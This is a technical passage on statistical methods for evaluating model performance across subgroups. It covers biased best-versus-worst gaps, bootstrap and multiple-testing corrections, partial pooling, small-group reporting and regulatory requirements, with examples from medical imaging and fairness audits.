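When several attributes define a group, its complement can be defined in different ways. For women under 25, it could be everyone else, including women aged 25 or over and men under 25. The *meval* toolbox (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) instead compares them with people who differ on every attribute, here men aged 25 or over. This gives a sharper contrast, but it leaves out some of the test set and doesn't show whether age or sex is responsible for a gap.

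### The gap between the best and the worst group

With more than two groups, a common summary is the highest estimate minus the lowest. This gap is biased upward because the highest estimate tends to come from a group whose sample overstates its performance, and the lowest from one whose sample understates it.

Suppose five groups have 20 positives and 180 negatives each, and the true AUROC is 0.85 in all of them. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.055. The expected difference between the largest and smallest of five independent normal values is 2.33 standard deviations, so the expected gap between the highest and lowest AUROC estimates is 0.13, although the true gap is zero.

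| Equal groups of 200 cases | Expected gap with no true difference |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.21 |

An ordinary test of the best group against the worst doesn't account for the fact that the two were chosen because their scores were the highest and lowest. With five equal groups that do not truly differ, it finds a "significant" gap at the 5% level 29% of the time. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, the observed gap would have to exceed 0.21 instead of the usual 0.15.

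The bootstrap makes the bias worse. The observed AUROCs already contain one round of sampling error, and resampling adds another of about the same size. The variance across groups roughly doubles, so the average gap among the replicates is about 0.18. Because most replicates lie above the observed gap, the BCa correction $z_0$ moves both limits down. But the limits are still percentiles of the replicates, and practically every replicate has a gap above zero, so the interval excludes zero even when the true gap is zero.

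*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examines six summaries of the differences between groups, including this one, and finds that all of them overestimate these differences. As a result, a model can look less fair across an attribute with many groups, such as language, than across one with few, such as age, even when the true differences are the same size. Decision-makers might then accept lower accuracy to fix a disparity that doesn't exist.

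They propose a correction, but for a different summary, the variance of the group figures. If $Y_k$ is the estimate for group $k$, $\sigma_k^2$ its sampling variance and $K$ the number of groups, then the expected variance of the estimates is

$$E[\text{Var}(Y)] = \text{Var}(\text{true values}) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2$$

Subtracting the average sampling variance from the observed variance between subgroups, and setting any negative result to zero, gives a corrected estimate of that variance. For example, suppose the five groups above have AUROCs of 0.78, 0.82, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.92, a gap of 0.14 between best and worst. The variance of the five values is 0.0029 and the average sampling variance is 0.0030, so the corrected estimate is zero, and sampling error alone can account for all the variation.

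A bootstrap interval needs a second correction. In one of their simulations, 100 groups of 50 people all have a true accuracy of 0.8. The sampling variance of each group's accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.2/50 = 0.0032$. Among the replicates, the variance across groups averages about 0.0063, so subtracting 0.0032 once still leaves about half of it. The double-corrected estimator subtracts both rounds of error from every replicate:

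$$\hat\sigma_k^{2*} = Y_k^*(1-Y_k^*)\left(\frac{2}{n_k} - \frac{1}{n_k^2}\right)$$

Here $Y_k^*$ is the group's accuracy in the resample and $n_k$ is its size. The table gives the coverage of 95% percentile intervals for the between-group variance over 1,000 simulated data sets.

| 100 groups, 5,000 people | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
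| Unequal sizes, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, accuracy from 0.1 to 0.9 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, accuracy from 0.1 to 0.9 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

Lum and colleagues also trained a model to predict from US census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. American Indian and Eskimo people made up 0.9% of the test data, and people over 85 made up 0.1%. The uncorrected intervals for the variance in recall excluded zero for both race and age, but the intervals with the double correction included zero.

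For AUROC, the same reasoning suggests subtracting about twice the DeLong variance in each replicate, but this is an extrapolation because the simulations covered only proportions. The method also doesn't give an interval for the gap between the best and worst group, so anyone who has to report that gap should at least also report the gap expected from chance alone.

### Testing many subgroups

If an auditor tests 15 subgroups at the 5% level and the model works equally well in all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 54%, assuming the tests are independent. There are two common ways to control this risk.

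The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less. Holm's version gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real differences between subgroups. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

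The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged subgroups. With $k$ tests, it finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05\,i/k$, then flags the subgroups with the $i$ smallest p-values.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
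| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.600 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni flags one subgroup here, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four. Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, which makes more sense for a screening audit, where someone will follow up each flagged group and missing a problem is worse than checking a group unnecessarily. A published claim that the model fails a particular group needs the stricter family-wise error control that Bonferroni and Holm provide.

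Stricter thresholds also increase the minimum detectable difference. With a Bonferroni correction for 15 tests, it rises from 0.23 to 0.31 when comparing the group of 100 with the group of 1,000.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the tests are correlated. In *A Wild Bootstrap approach for the selection of biomarkers*, Zapf, Brunner and Konietschke (2015) estimate that correlation and use it to build simultaneous intervals for several AUROCs, with a resampling method for small studies. They compare several diagnostic tests on the same patients, for example four markers measured in 26 patients with cystic fibrosis and 41 without. Separate subgroups are independent of each other, and their gaps from the reference group are correlated only because they share it. When two groups of 100 are compared with the same 1,000 cases, the correlation is about 0.09, so Bonferroni is only slightly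 stricter than necessary. When the two groups and the reference group are all the same size, the correlation is 0.5.

A permutation test randomly reassigns the group labels thousands of times, keeping each group's numbers of positives and negatives fixed. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles in which the gap between groups is at least as large as the observed gap. The test also works for the gap between the best- and worst-performing groups, because the shuffled gaps have the same upward bias as the observed one.

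For AUROC, though, the shuffling test assumes that positives have the same score distribution in every group, and that negatives do too. Two groups can have the same AUROC but very different score distributions, and the test may then reject too often or too rarely. To correct this, Cyrus DiCiccio and colleagues proposed in 2020 to divide the gap by its estimated standard error in every shuffle.

### Two audits and a toolbox

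*KAISEN* uses several of these methods on synthetic patients, with 12,000 for each of 16 diseases. Its main metric is the equalized-odds difference, which is the largest gap between any two groups in either recall or false-positive rate. It shuffles group labels 5,000 times within each outcome and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure across diseases and attributes. Shuffling avoids the complication with AUROC here, because yes-or-no decisions have the same distribution in two groups exactly when the rates are equal.

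The paper also computes a minimum detectable difference for each attribute from the number of positives in its smallest group. For age, the observed gap averages 0.113 and the minimum detectable difference is 0.33. The test found no significant age gap for any of the 16 diseases, and the paper rightly does not take this as evidence that the model treats ages equally. Across 15 attributes, the rank correlation between the size of the gap and the number of diseases with a significant result was 0.56. Dividing each gap by its minimum detectable difference raised the correlation to 0.78.

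This measure is rough, and it is more useful for explaining a null result than for predicting one. Twelve of the 15 attributes had a gap below their minimum detectable difference, but ten of those were significant in at least 11 diseases. The formula assumes every group is as small as the smallest one, and it ignores the negatives, which determine the false-positive rate and outnumber the positives.

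The largest gap in the audit, 0.703, was between combinations of race and insurance. The smallest of the 14 combinations contained three positives on average, so its recall could take few values other than 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Chance alone would produce a large gap between the best and the worst of such groups. The paper did not test the combinations and makes no claim about them.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* studies the detection of an enlarged heart in 22,281 real chest X-rays. It examines 17 subgroups defined by recorded attributes and 15 found by a clustering algorithm. The researchers fitted the algorithm on a separate validation set, so poor results on the test data did not influence the choice of subgroups. They compared each subgroup with its complement, using a DeLong test for independent samples for AUROC and a test of proportions for the other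 metrics, with a Bonferroni correction.

Among the 17 recorded subgroups, accuracy differed significantly in eight and recall in six. The paper reports only one significant AUROC gap in all its experiments, for a subgroup discovered by clustering. Its AUROC was 0.67, which is 0.188 lower than its complement's. The clustering used the model's predictions, and this subgroup consists mostly of images with high scores. The model classified 98% of the subgroup's positives and 98% of its negatives as positive. Ranking cases within a narrow band of scores is harder than ranking cases across the full range, so some of this gap probably comes from how the algorithm formed the subgroup.

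The claim that only one AUROC gap is significant also conflicts with the paper's own intervals. The AUROC is 0.88 for patients up to 60 and 0.83 for older patients, and both intervals have a half-width of 0.01. The two groups are complements, with about 10,000 and 12,000 images. The gap of 0.05 is about seven standard errors, so it would remain significant after any reasonable Bonferroni correction. Either the intervals or the reported test results must be wrong.

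The meval toolbox implements this kind of analysis for medical imaging. It uses DeLong intervals for AUROC, but switches to a method by Newcombe for groups of 50 or fewer cases and for perfect separation. It can also compute percentile intervals from a stratified bootstrap, but not BCa intervals. For significance testing, it uses DiCiccio's version of the permutation test with Holm's correction. Users set a minimum group size and the maximum number of attributes to combine. Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing which subgroups to test after seeing the results. Testing every group against its complement avoids this.

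In one example, a model identifies chest X-rays with no abnormalities. Its specificity differed significantly between racial groups, but its AUROC did not. The test set was designed to have about 35 positives per group for each label. If the AUROC is about 0.8 and each group has about 350 images, the minimum detectable difference in AUROC between one group and the other four is 0.12 to 0.14 before correcting for multiple tests. The test could therefore easily have missed an AUROC gap of 0.10, although the groups' ROC curves do look similar.

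### What equal AUROCs can hide

A subgroup's AUROC measures only how well the model ranks positives above negatives within that subgroup. Suppose group A has two positives with scores of 0.90 and 0.80 and two negatives at 0.60 and 0.50, while group B has positives at 0.40 and 0.35 and negatives at 0.20 and 0.10. Both groups have an AUROC of 1. But every negative in A scores higher than every positive in B, so the AUROC for all eight cases is 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.45, the model flags everyone in A and no one in B.

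A milder version of this occurs in the chest X-ray study. Black patients had the same AUROC as the full data set (0.86), but their recall was higher (0.60 compared with 0.47) and their specificity was lower (0.89 compared with 0.94). This is probably because their scores are generally higher, so the same cut-off flags more of them. The specificity gap in meval's example has the same explanation, since the groups lie at different points on similar curves. An audit of a model with a fixed cut-off should therefore compare recall and specificity at that cut-off. An audit of a model that ranks patients for a limited resource should also compute the AUROC for positives of one group against negatives of the other, with an interval from the same bootstrap.

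A true gap in AUROC between subgroups need not come from a flaw in the model. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris et al., 2025) shows that even the best possible model generally performs differently across groups, because the groups differ in their mix of cases. Suppose a model knows every patient's exact risk of a disease. In one group, half the patients have a risk of 10% and half have a risk of 90%, and the model's AUROC is 0.90. In another group, half have a risk of 40% and half have a risk of 60%, and the AUROC is 0.60. No model with the same information could do better for the second group, so equalizing the two AUROCs would require making the model worse for the first.

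To help interpret a performance gap, Pfohl and colleagues also suggest reweighting the whole population so that its mix of cases, such as ages and diagnoses, matches the subgroup's, then comparing the model's performance on the weighted population and the subgroup. If the two agree, the mix of cases can account for the gap. On US census data, the mix of cases explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups when predicting income than when predicting enrolment in public health insurance. In the insurance task, giving the model each person's group also improved its predictions for nearly all groups, a sign that people with the same characteristics had different chances of being enrolled depending on their group. Passing this comparison doesn't show that a model predicts well, because a poorly fitted model that ignores group membership can pass as easily as the best possible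 one.

These comparisons assume that the recorded outcomes are correct and the test cases are representative. KAISEN describes a well-known case in which no measure of accuracy, including AUROC, would have been enough. A widely used American algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients because its developers used health costs as a proxy for health needs, and the health system had spent less on Black patients. An audit that scored the algorithm against costs could have found the same AUROC in both groups.

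## Reporting subgroup results, including groups too small to judge

Even a large test set can leave some subgroups with almost no patients. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients, which included 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and six Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 subgroups defined by race, age and sex, eight had fewer than 10 patients and nearly half had fewer than 25.

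When a group is too small to judge, an evaluator can publish its result with a wide interval, withhold the result, merge the group with others, borrow information from other groups, or label more cases. To compare these choices, suppose that 10% of cases are positive in each of three groups. Group A has 1,000 cases and an AUROC of 0.88, group B has 500 cases and an AUROC of 0.87, and group C has 100 cases and an AUROC of 0.70.

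### Publishing the wide interval

The logit interval for group C is 0.49 to 0.85, so the model may be useless for this group or nearly as good as it is for the others. Ten positives are too few to narrow that range. The interval is still worth publishing, because a later reviewer could combine results from three hospitals, each based on 10 positives, into one based on 30.

The drawback is that people remember the 0.70 but not the interval. A table with 32 subgroups will also contain some alarming figures by chance. With fewer than ten positives, the interval may cover the true value less often than it should. Printing the interval first, or omitting the estimate, reduces the first problem but not the other two.

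### Minimum counts and merged groups

Many evaluators set a minimum group size and withhold results for smaller groups. This keeps noisy estimates out of the table, and it can protect privacy when a group has only two or three members. But Herlihy and colleagues point out that evaluators usually exclude small groups or fold them into a category such as "other", so an audit can miss harm to those people.

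A minimum count should apply to the cases in each metric's denominator, and for AUROC to the smaller class. A minimum of 30 total cases would admit a group with three positives, which is too few for recall or AUROC. Group C, with 90 negatives and 10 positives, gives a reasonable estimate of specificity but a poor one of recall. Five cases in the smaller class is a defensible minimum for AUROC, because no ordinary interval has good evidence supporting it below that. Groups below the minimum should stay in the table with their counts, so that readers can see that they exist and could not be evaluated.

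Merging groups raises the count but can hide a poor result in one of them. If a group with 10 positives has a recall of 0.60 and two neighbouring groups with 20 positives each have a recall of 0.90, the merged recall is 42/50 = 0.84. Merging is easier to defend when the evaluator has a reason, before seeing any results, to expect the groups to be alike. That is probably true of patients aged 80 to 84 and 85 to 89, but rarely of an "Other" category, whose members may have nothing in common except that their groups are small.

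The extreme form of merging gives every group the overall figure. *SureMap* (2024) compared ways to estimate subgroup performance and found that this one worked best only when data were extremely scarce. Using the overall figure did worse than the alternatives with even modestly more data, and did worse on small groups.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

Partial pooling is a compromise between a group's own figure and the average of all groups. The less data a group has, the further its estimate moves towards the average. In the version known as empirical Bayes, the estimate for group $k$ is

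$$\hat\mu_k = \hat\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_k^2}\,(Y_k - \hat\mu)$$

Here $Y_k$ is the group's own estimate, $\sigma_k^2$ is its sampling variance, $\hat\mu$ is a weighted average over the groups, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true values across groups. The analyst estimates $\tau^2$ with a subtraction much like the one Lum and colleagues use.

For groups A, B and C, the formulas in Herlihy and colleagues' paper give an average of 0.848 and a $\tau$ of 0.046. Each standard error in the table is calculated for the group's size at an AUROC of 0.85, so that an unlucky estimate doesn't influence its own weight.

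| Group | Cases | Own AUROC | Standard error | Weight on own figure | Partially pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.025 | 77% | 0.87 |
| B | 500 | 0.87 | 0.035 | 63% | 0.86 |
| C | 100 | 0.70 | 0.078 | 26% | 0.81 |

If group C's low AUROC is mostly due to chance, the pooled estimate of 0.81 is closer to the truth than 0.70, and partial pooling makes smaller errors on average over many groups. But if the model's true AUROC for group C is 0.70, the pooled estimate is 0.11 too high, and its 95% interval, 0.73 to 0.89, excludes the true value. Pooling also shrinks the gap between A and C from 0.18 to 0.06. The interval for that gap is 0.02 to 0.40 on the groups' own figures, so an auditor who looked only at the pooled figures could miss a gap that the raw data support.

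Partial pooling can therefore hide poor performance in small groups that differ from the rest, while barely changing the figures for large groups. In a fairness audit, those small groups are often the minorities that the audit is meant to protect. Herlihy and colleagues found this effect in data on five commercial speech-recognition systems. Black men had the highest word error rate and white women the lowest, and pooling moved both towards the middle. The effect was stronger when the analysis first averaged each speaker's recordings, because this reduced 4,282 recordings to 105 speaker averages.

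Three groups also say very little about $\tau^2$, so a real analysis needs many more.

Structured regression, the method Herlihy and colleagues propose, borrows information across subgroups more selectively. It fits a regression to the subgroup figures, using race, age and sex, subgroup averages of variables such as earlier hospital stays, and a separate term for every subgroup. A penalty reduces the number of terms the regression uses. With no penalty, each group keeps its own figure, and with a very large one, all groups get the same figure. Cross-validation chooses a value in between. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can then draw on other Hispanic patients, other women and other patients over 80. A problem that affects only that combination is still hard to see, because the penalty shrinks the subgroup's own term.

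On 20 test sets of 5,000 admissions, structured regression gave much more accurate estimates than the plain subgroup figures, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Empirical Bayes did about as well. The intervals improved far less. Those from structured regression had close to the intended coverage but were at most 20% narrower than the standard ones.

*Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) pools the scores instead of the metric by fitting a statistical model of how scores depend on the true outcome, on attributes such as age, sex and race, and on other patient characteristics. The method then simulates many scores for each subgroup and computes the AUROC from them. The gains over the plain AUROC estimates were largest in small groups. But in simulated data where scores depended on combinations of attributes that the fitted model left out, the method's estimates were much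 worse than the plain ones.

Miller and colleagues therefore compare how well the model fits held-out cases with how well a smooth curve fitted to the subgroup alone does. If the curve fits better, they go back to the plain estimate. This is a sensible safeguard, but a group with eight cases provides little data for the comparison, so the safeguard is probably weakest in small groups, where the evaluator needs it most.

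Miller and colleagues describe their model-based intervals as slightly overconfident for AUROC, while Herlihy and colleagues found coverage well below the intended level using the same diabetes records. However, Herlihy and colleagues evaluated a different prediction model and left the terms for race-age-sex combinations out of the scoring model. Pooled estimates are also correlated because they share data, so the usual standard error for a gap between two groups, which adds the two variances as if the estimates were independent, does not apply. Miller and colleagues leave that problem for further study.

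A milder option is to pool only the variance across groups, which leaves each group's estimate unchanged and so can't hide a poor result. Herlihy and colleagues calculated each group's standard error from a variance averaged over all groups and divided by the group's size. These intervals had close to the intended coverage across six metrics, including AUROC, while percentile bootstrap intervals computed within each group had substantially lower coverage. For AUROC, dividing by the size of the smaller class would be safer, because the proportion of positives can differ between groups. If a report also gives partially pooled estimates, they belong in a separate column beside the unpooled ones.

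### Labelling more cases

Only new cases add information about the group itself. Increasing the number of positives in group C from 10 to 100 would reduce the interval's half-width from 0.19 to 0.06, but would require labelling 900 more cases from that group.

Some groups are too rare for a single institution to collect enough patients. At the rate of six in 5,000, a hospital would need about 83,000 diabetes patients to find 100 Hispanic women over 80. If a tenth of them were positive, the AUROC would still be computed from only 10 positives. Several hospitals would have to share data, or publish results that others can combine.

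### A test that changes method for small groups

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that adapts to group size. The test is for statistical parity, the difference between the share of a group that gets a favourable decision and the share of everyone else who does. It first counts favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group.

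The test uses an ordinary normal-approximation interval if all four counts are at least 30, and a Bayesian interval otherwise. The Bayesian interval starts from a flat prior, which has the same effect as adding one invented person to each of the four counts, much like Anglin's pseudo-count bootstrap. The test then draws many plausible sets of rates, computes the difference for each, and uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of those differences as the ends of the interval. Either way, an interval that excludes zero counts as a violation.

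One group in their census data shows why the switch matters. It had two members, and the model gave neither the favourable prediction. The bootstrap interval for the difference was −0.204 to −0.192. It looks very precise because every resample of these two people has a rate of zero, so its width reflects only the small uncertainty about everyone else. The Bayesian interval was −0.19 to 0.49.

That interval is wide enough to show the uncertainty, but most of it comes from the prior. It excludes the observed difference of about −0.20 because the invented cases pull the group's rate upwards. When Ferrara and colleagues replaced the flat prior with one based on the training data, the upper limit fell from 0.49 to as low as 0.00. Anyone who uses the Bayesian interval for a very small group should state the prior.

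Using 30 as the switching point matters less. Across all subgroups and 20 random splits of the census data, the test flagged 1,097 violations with a switching point of 30 and 1,098 with 10. Lowering it to 1 added about 60 flags, probably because the normal approximation understates the uncertainty in tiny groups.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculate what the test can detect in a group of a given size. If the model rejects half of all people, the test finds a disadvantage in a group of 10 only when at least nine are rejected. If the model rejects 90% of all people, the group needs at least 35 members, even if every one of them is rejected. This is because 35 people who each face a 90% chance of rejection will all be rejected with probability $0.9^{35}$, or about 2.5%. At that rejection rate, no test can find discrimination against a group of 20 from the outcomes alone.

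The test covers metrics computed from yes-or-no decisions, so it doesn't apply directly to AUROC.

### Calling a group unresolved

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a paper on training fairer models, uses these intervals to score unfairness. Its score, called "significant excess", is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or 0 if the interval contains zero. A gap of 0.20 with an interval of 0.05 to 0.35 therefore scores 0.05. The method then penalises a model during training mainly for gaps that the data support, which prevents it from reducing accuracy to correct gaps that are only noise.

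The significance test can miss real gaps in small groups. In a simulation, the model found 85% of positives in a large reference group and 70% in the test groups, a gap of 0.15. The table shows how often the significance test detected this gap. We calculated the last column using the ordinary formula for a proportion.

| Positives in the group | Share of runs that detected the gap | Predicted by formula |
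|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 11% |
| 30 | 52% | 43% |
| 120 | 95% | 95% |

These counts include only positives, so the groups were larger. The test flagged groups with no gap about 7% of the time, so with five positives a serious gap looks almost the same as no gap. Because the results roughly agree with the formula, an auditor can use it to predict such failures before collecting any data.

A summary of subgroup results can mislead when the groups are small. On a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, the test confirmed an average of 0.3 violations among about 31 subgroups. The model looks fair by that count, but the subgroups had only about 11 positives each, so the test may have missed violations.

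*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating groups too small to judge as unresolved and publishing the raw gaps, intervals, counts and a minimum detectable difference alongside the paper's own score. An evaluator can then collect more data, pool groups, or adopt rules that don't depend on statistical significance. Where there is reason to suspect harm, the paper turns to evidence about how the decision procedure works, which features it uses, how the protected attribute could affect the outcome, and documented practice. For example, reading the design of the American health algorithm that used costs as a proxy for need would have revealed the problem at any sample size.

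A report should define "unresolved" so that readers don't take it to mean "fine". An evaluator can call performance similar if the whole interval for the gap lies within the tolerance set in advance, report a gap if the interval excludes zero, and call any other result unresolved. If the interval excludes zero but lies entirely within the tolerance, the report should state both facts.

### What to state for each subgroup

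A reader can only judge a subgroup figure if the report gives the following.

- The numbers of positives and negatives, and the number of patients or other independent units if these differ from the number of cases.
- The estimate, the interval and the method behind the interval.
- What the bootstrap resampled, and whether it kept the class sizes fixed.
- The number of replicates, and how many resamples the analyst discarded because the metric was undefined.
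- The number of subgroups examined, including those that don't appear in the table, and whether the analyst chose them before seeing the results.

Here is a row for the thirteen-case example, presented as one of 14 subgroups in a larger test set.

| Subgroup | Positives | Negatives | AUROC | 95% interval | Method | Unit resampled | Replicates (discarded) | Subgroups examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
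| Women over 80 | 5 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.55 to 1.00 | BCa, stratified by class | Patient | 10,000 (0) | 14, chosen in advance |

An unstratified bootstrap would have discarded about 18 of the 10,000 resamples because they contained no positives. A note under the table should add that the lower limit is at the 0.4th percentile of the replicates and depends heavily on one patient. Without that patient, the AUROC would be 0.97.

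### Checking someone else's interval

A reader can use the variance formulas to check a published interval in a few minutes. Suppose a paper reports an AUROC of 0.91 with a confidence interval half-width of 0.02 for a subgroup with 12 positives and 200 negatives.

1. The exponential version of the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.057 and a half-width of 0.11. The version that assumes normal scores gives 0.08.
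2. The worst-case variance, $A(1-A)/m$, gives a half-width of 0.16. A much wider interval than that suggests repeated measurements or a miscounted class.
3. For an optimistic limit, suppose that all 12 positives had exactly the same placement value, 0.91. Only the negatives would then contribute to the variance, and the half-width would still be 0.04.

The reported half-width of 0.02 is half of even that optimistic figure, so something is wrong. A half-width that small would require roughly 200 to 380 positives with the same ratio of negatives to positives.

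The size of the error sometimes points to its cause. Treating all 2,400 pairs as independent would give a half-width of 0.011. Treating the AUROC as a proportion of all 212 cases gives a standard error of 0.02, so the authors may have printed that standard error as a half-width. They may also have resampled several predictions per patient, copied the interval for the whole test set, or reported the spread between training runs, which does not measure how much the AUROC would vary with a different sample of test patients.

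### How often papers give intervals

*Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) reviewed all 221 papers on segmentation (outlining structures in images) from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image analysis. Of these papers, 83% claimed to beat the state of the art, but just over half gave no measure of variability and only one gave confidence intervals.

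The researchers then reconstructed intervals for 77 of the papers from the published averages and test set sizes. The median interval was 0.03 wide, while the median lead of the best method over the runner-up was 0.01. Some of these leads may still be real, because two methods tested on the same images can differ reliably even when their separate intervals overlap.

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) added 126 classification papers from the same conference. More than 80% of the classification and segmentation papers printed the best method's results in bold, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether a difference was significant. The median classification test set had 500 images, so a subgroup that makes up a tenth of it has 50. A quarter of these test sets had fewer than 100 images in total.

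The omission extends beyond medical imaging. Fewer than half of the psychology articles in Anglin's informal search gave any measure of uncertainty. None of these surveys counted intervals for subgroups, but they are probably rarer still, since most papers omit intervals even for their main result.

### What official rules ask for

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline for studies of clinical prediction models, asks for performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, but doesn't set a minimum subgroup size.

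André and colleagues write that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires confidence intervals when companies submit AI-enabled devices for approval, while Christodoulou and colleagues write of recommendations. FDA guidance documents don't bind companies, but regulations for particular types of device do. The regulations for medical image analysers, and for software that helps diagnose lesions suspicious for cancer, require enough test cases from important subsets of patients to characterise both the performance and its confidence interval in each subset. They don't specify how many cases are enough.

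New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Auditors compare the rates at which a tool selects applicants of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The rules adopted in 2023 let an auditor leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must justify the exclusion and still give the category's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate. The rules don't require confidence intervals.

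The disclosure requirement is a good model for any minimum-count rule, but a percentage is the wrong threshold. In an audit of 50,000 applicants, a category of 900 falls below 2%, although the confidence interval for a selection rate of 0.30 would have a half-width of 0.03. In an audit of 400 applicants, a category of 10 is above 2%, and the interval for the same rate would have a half-width of 0.28.
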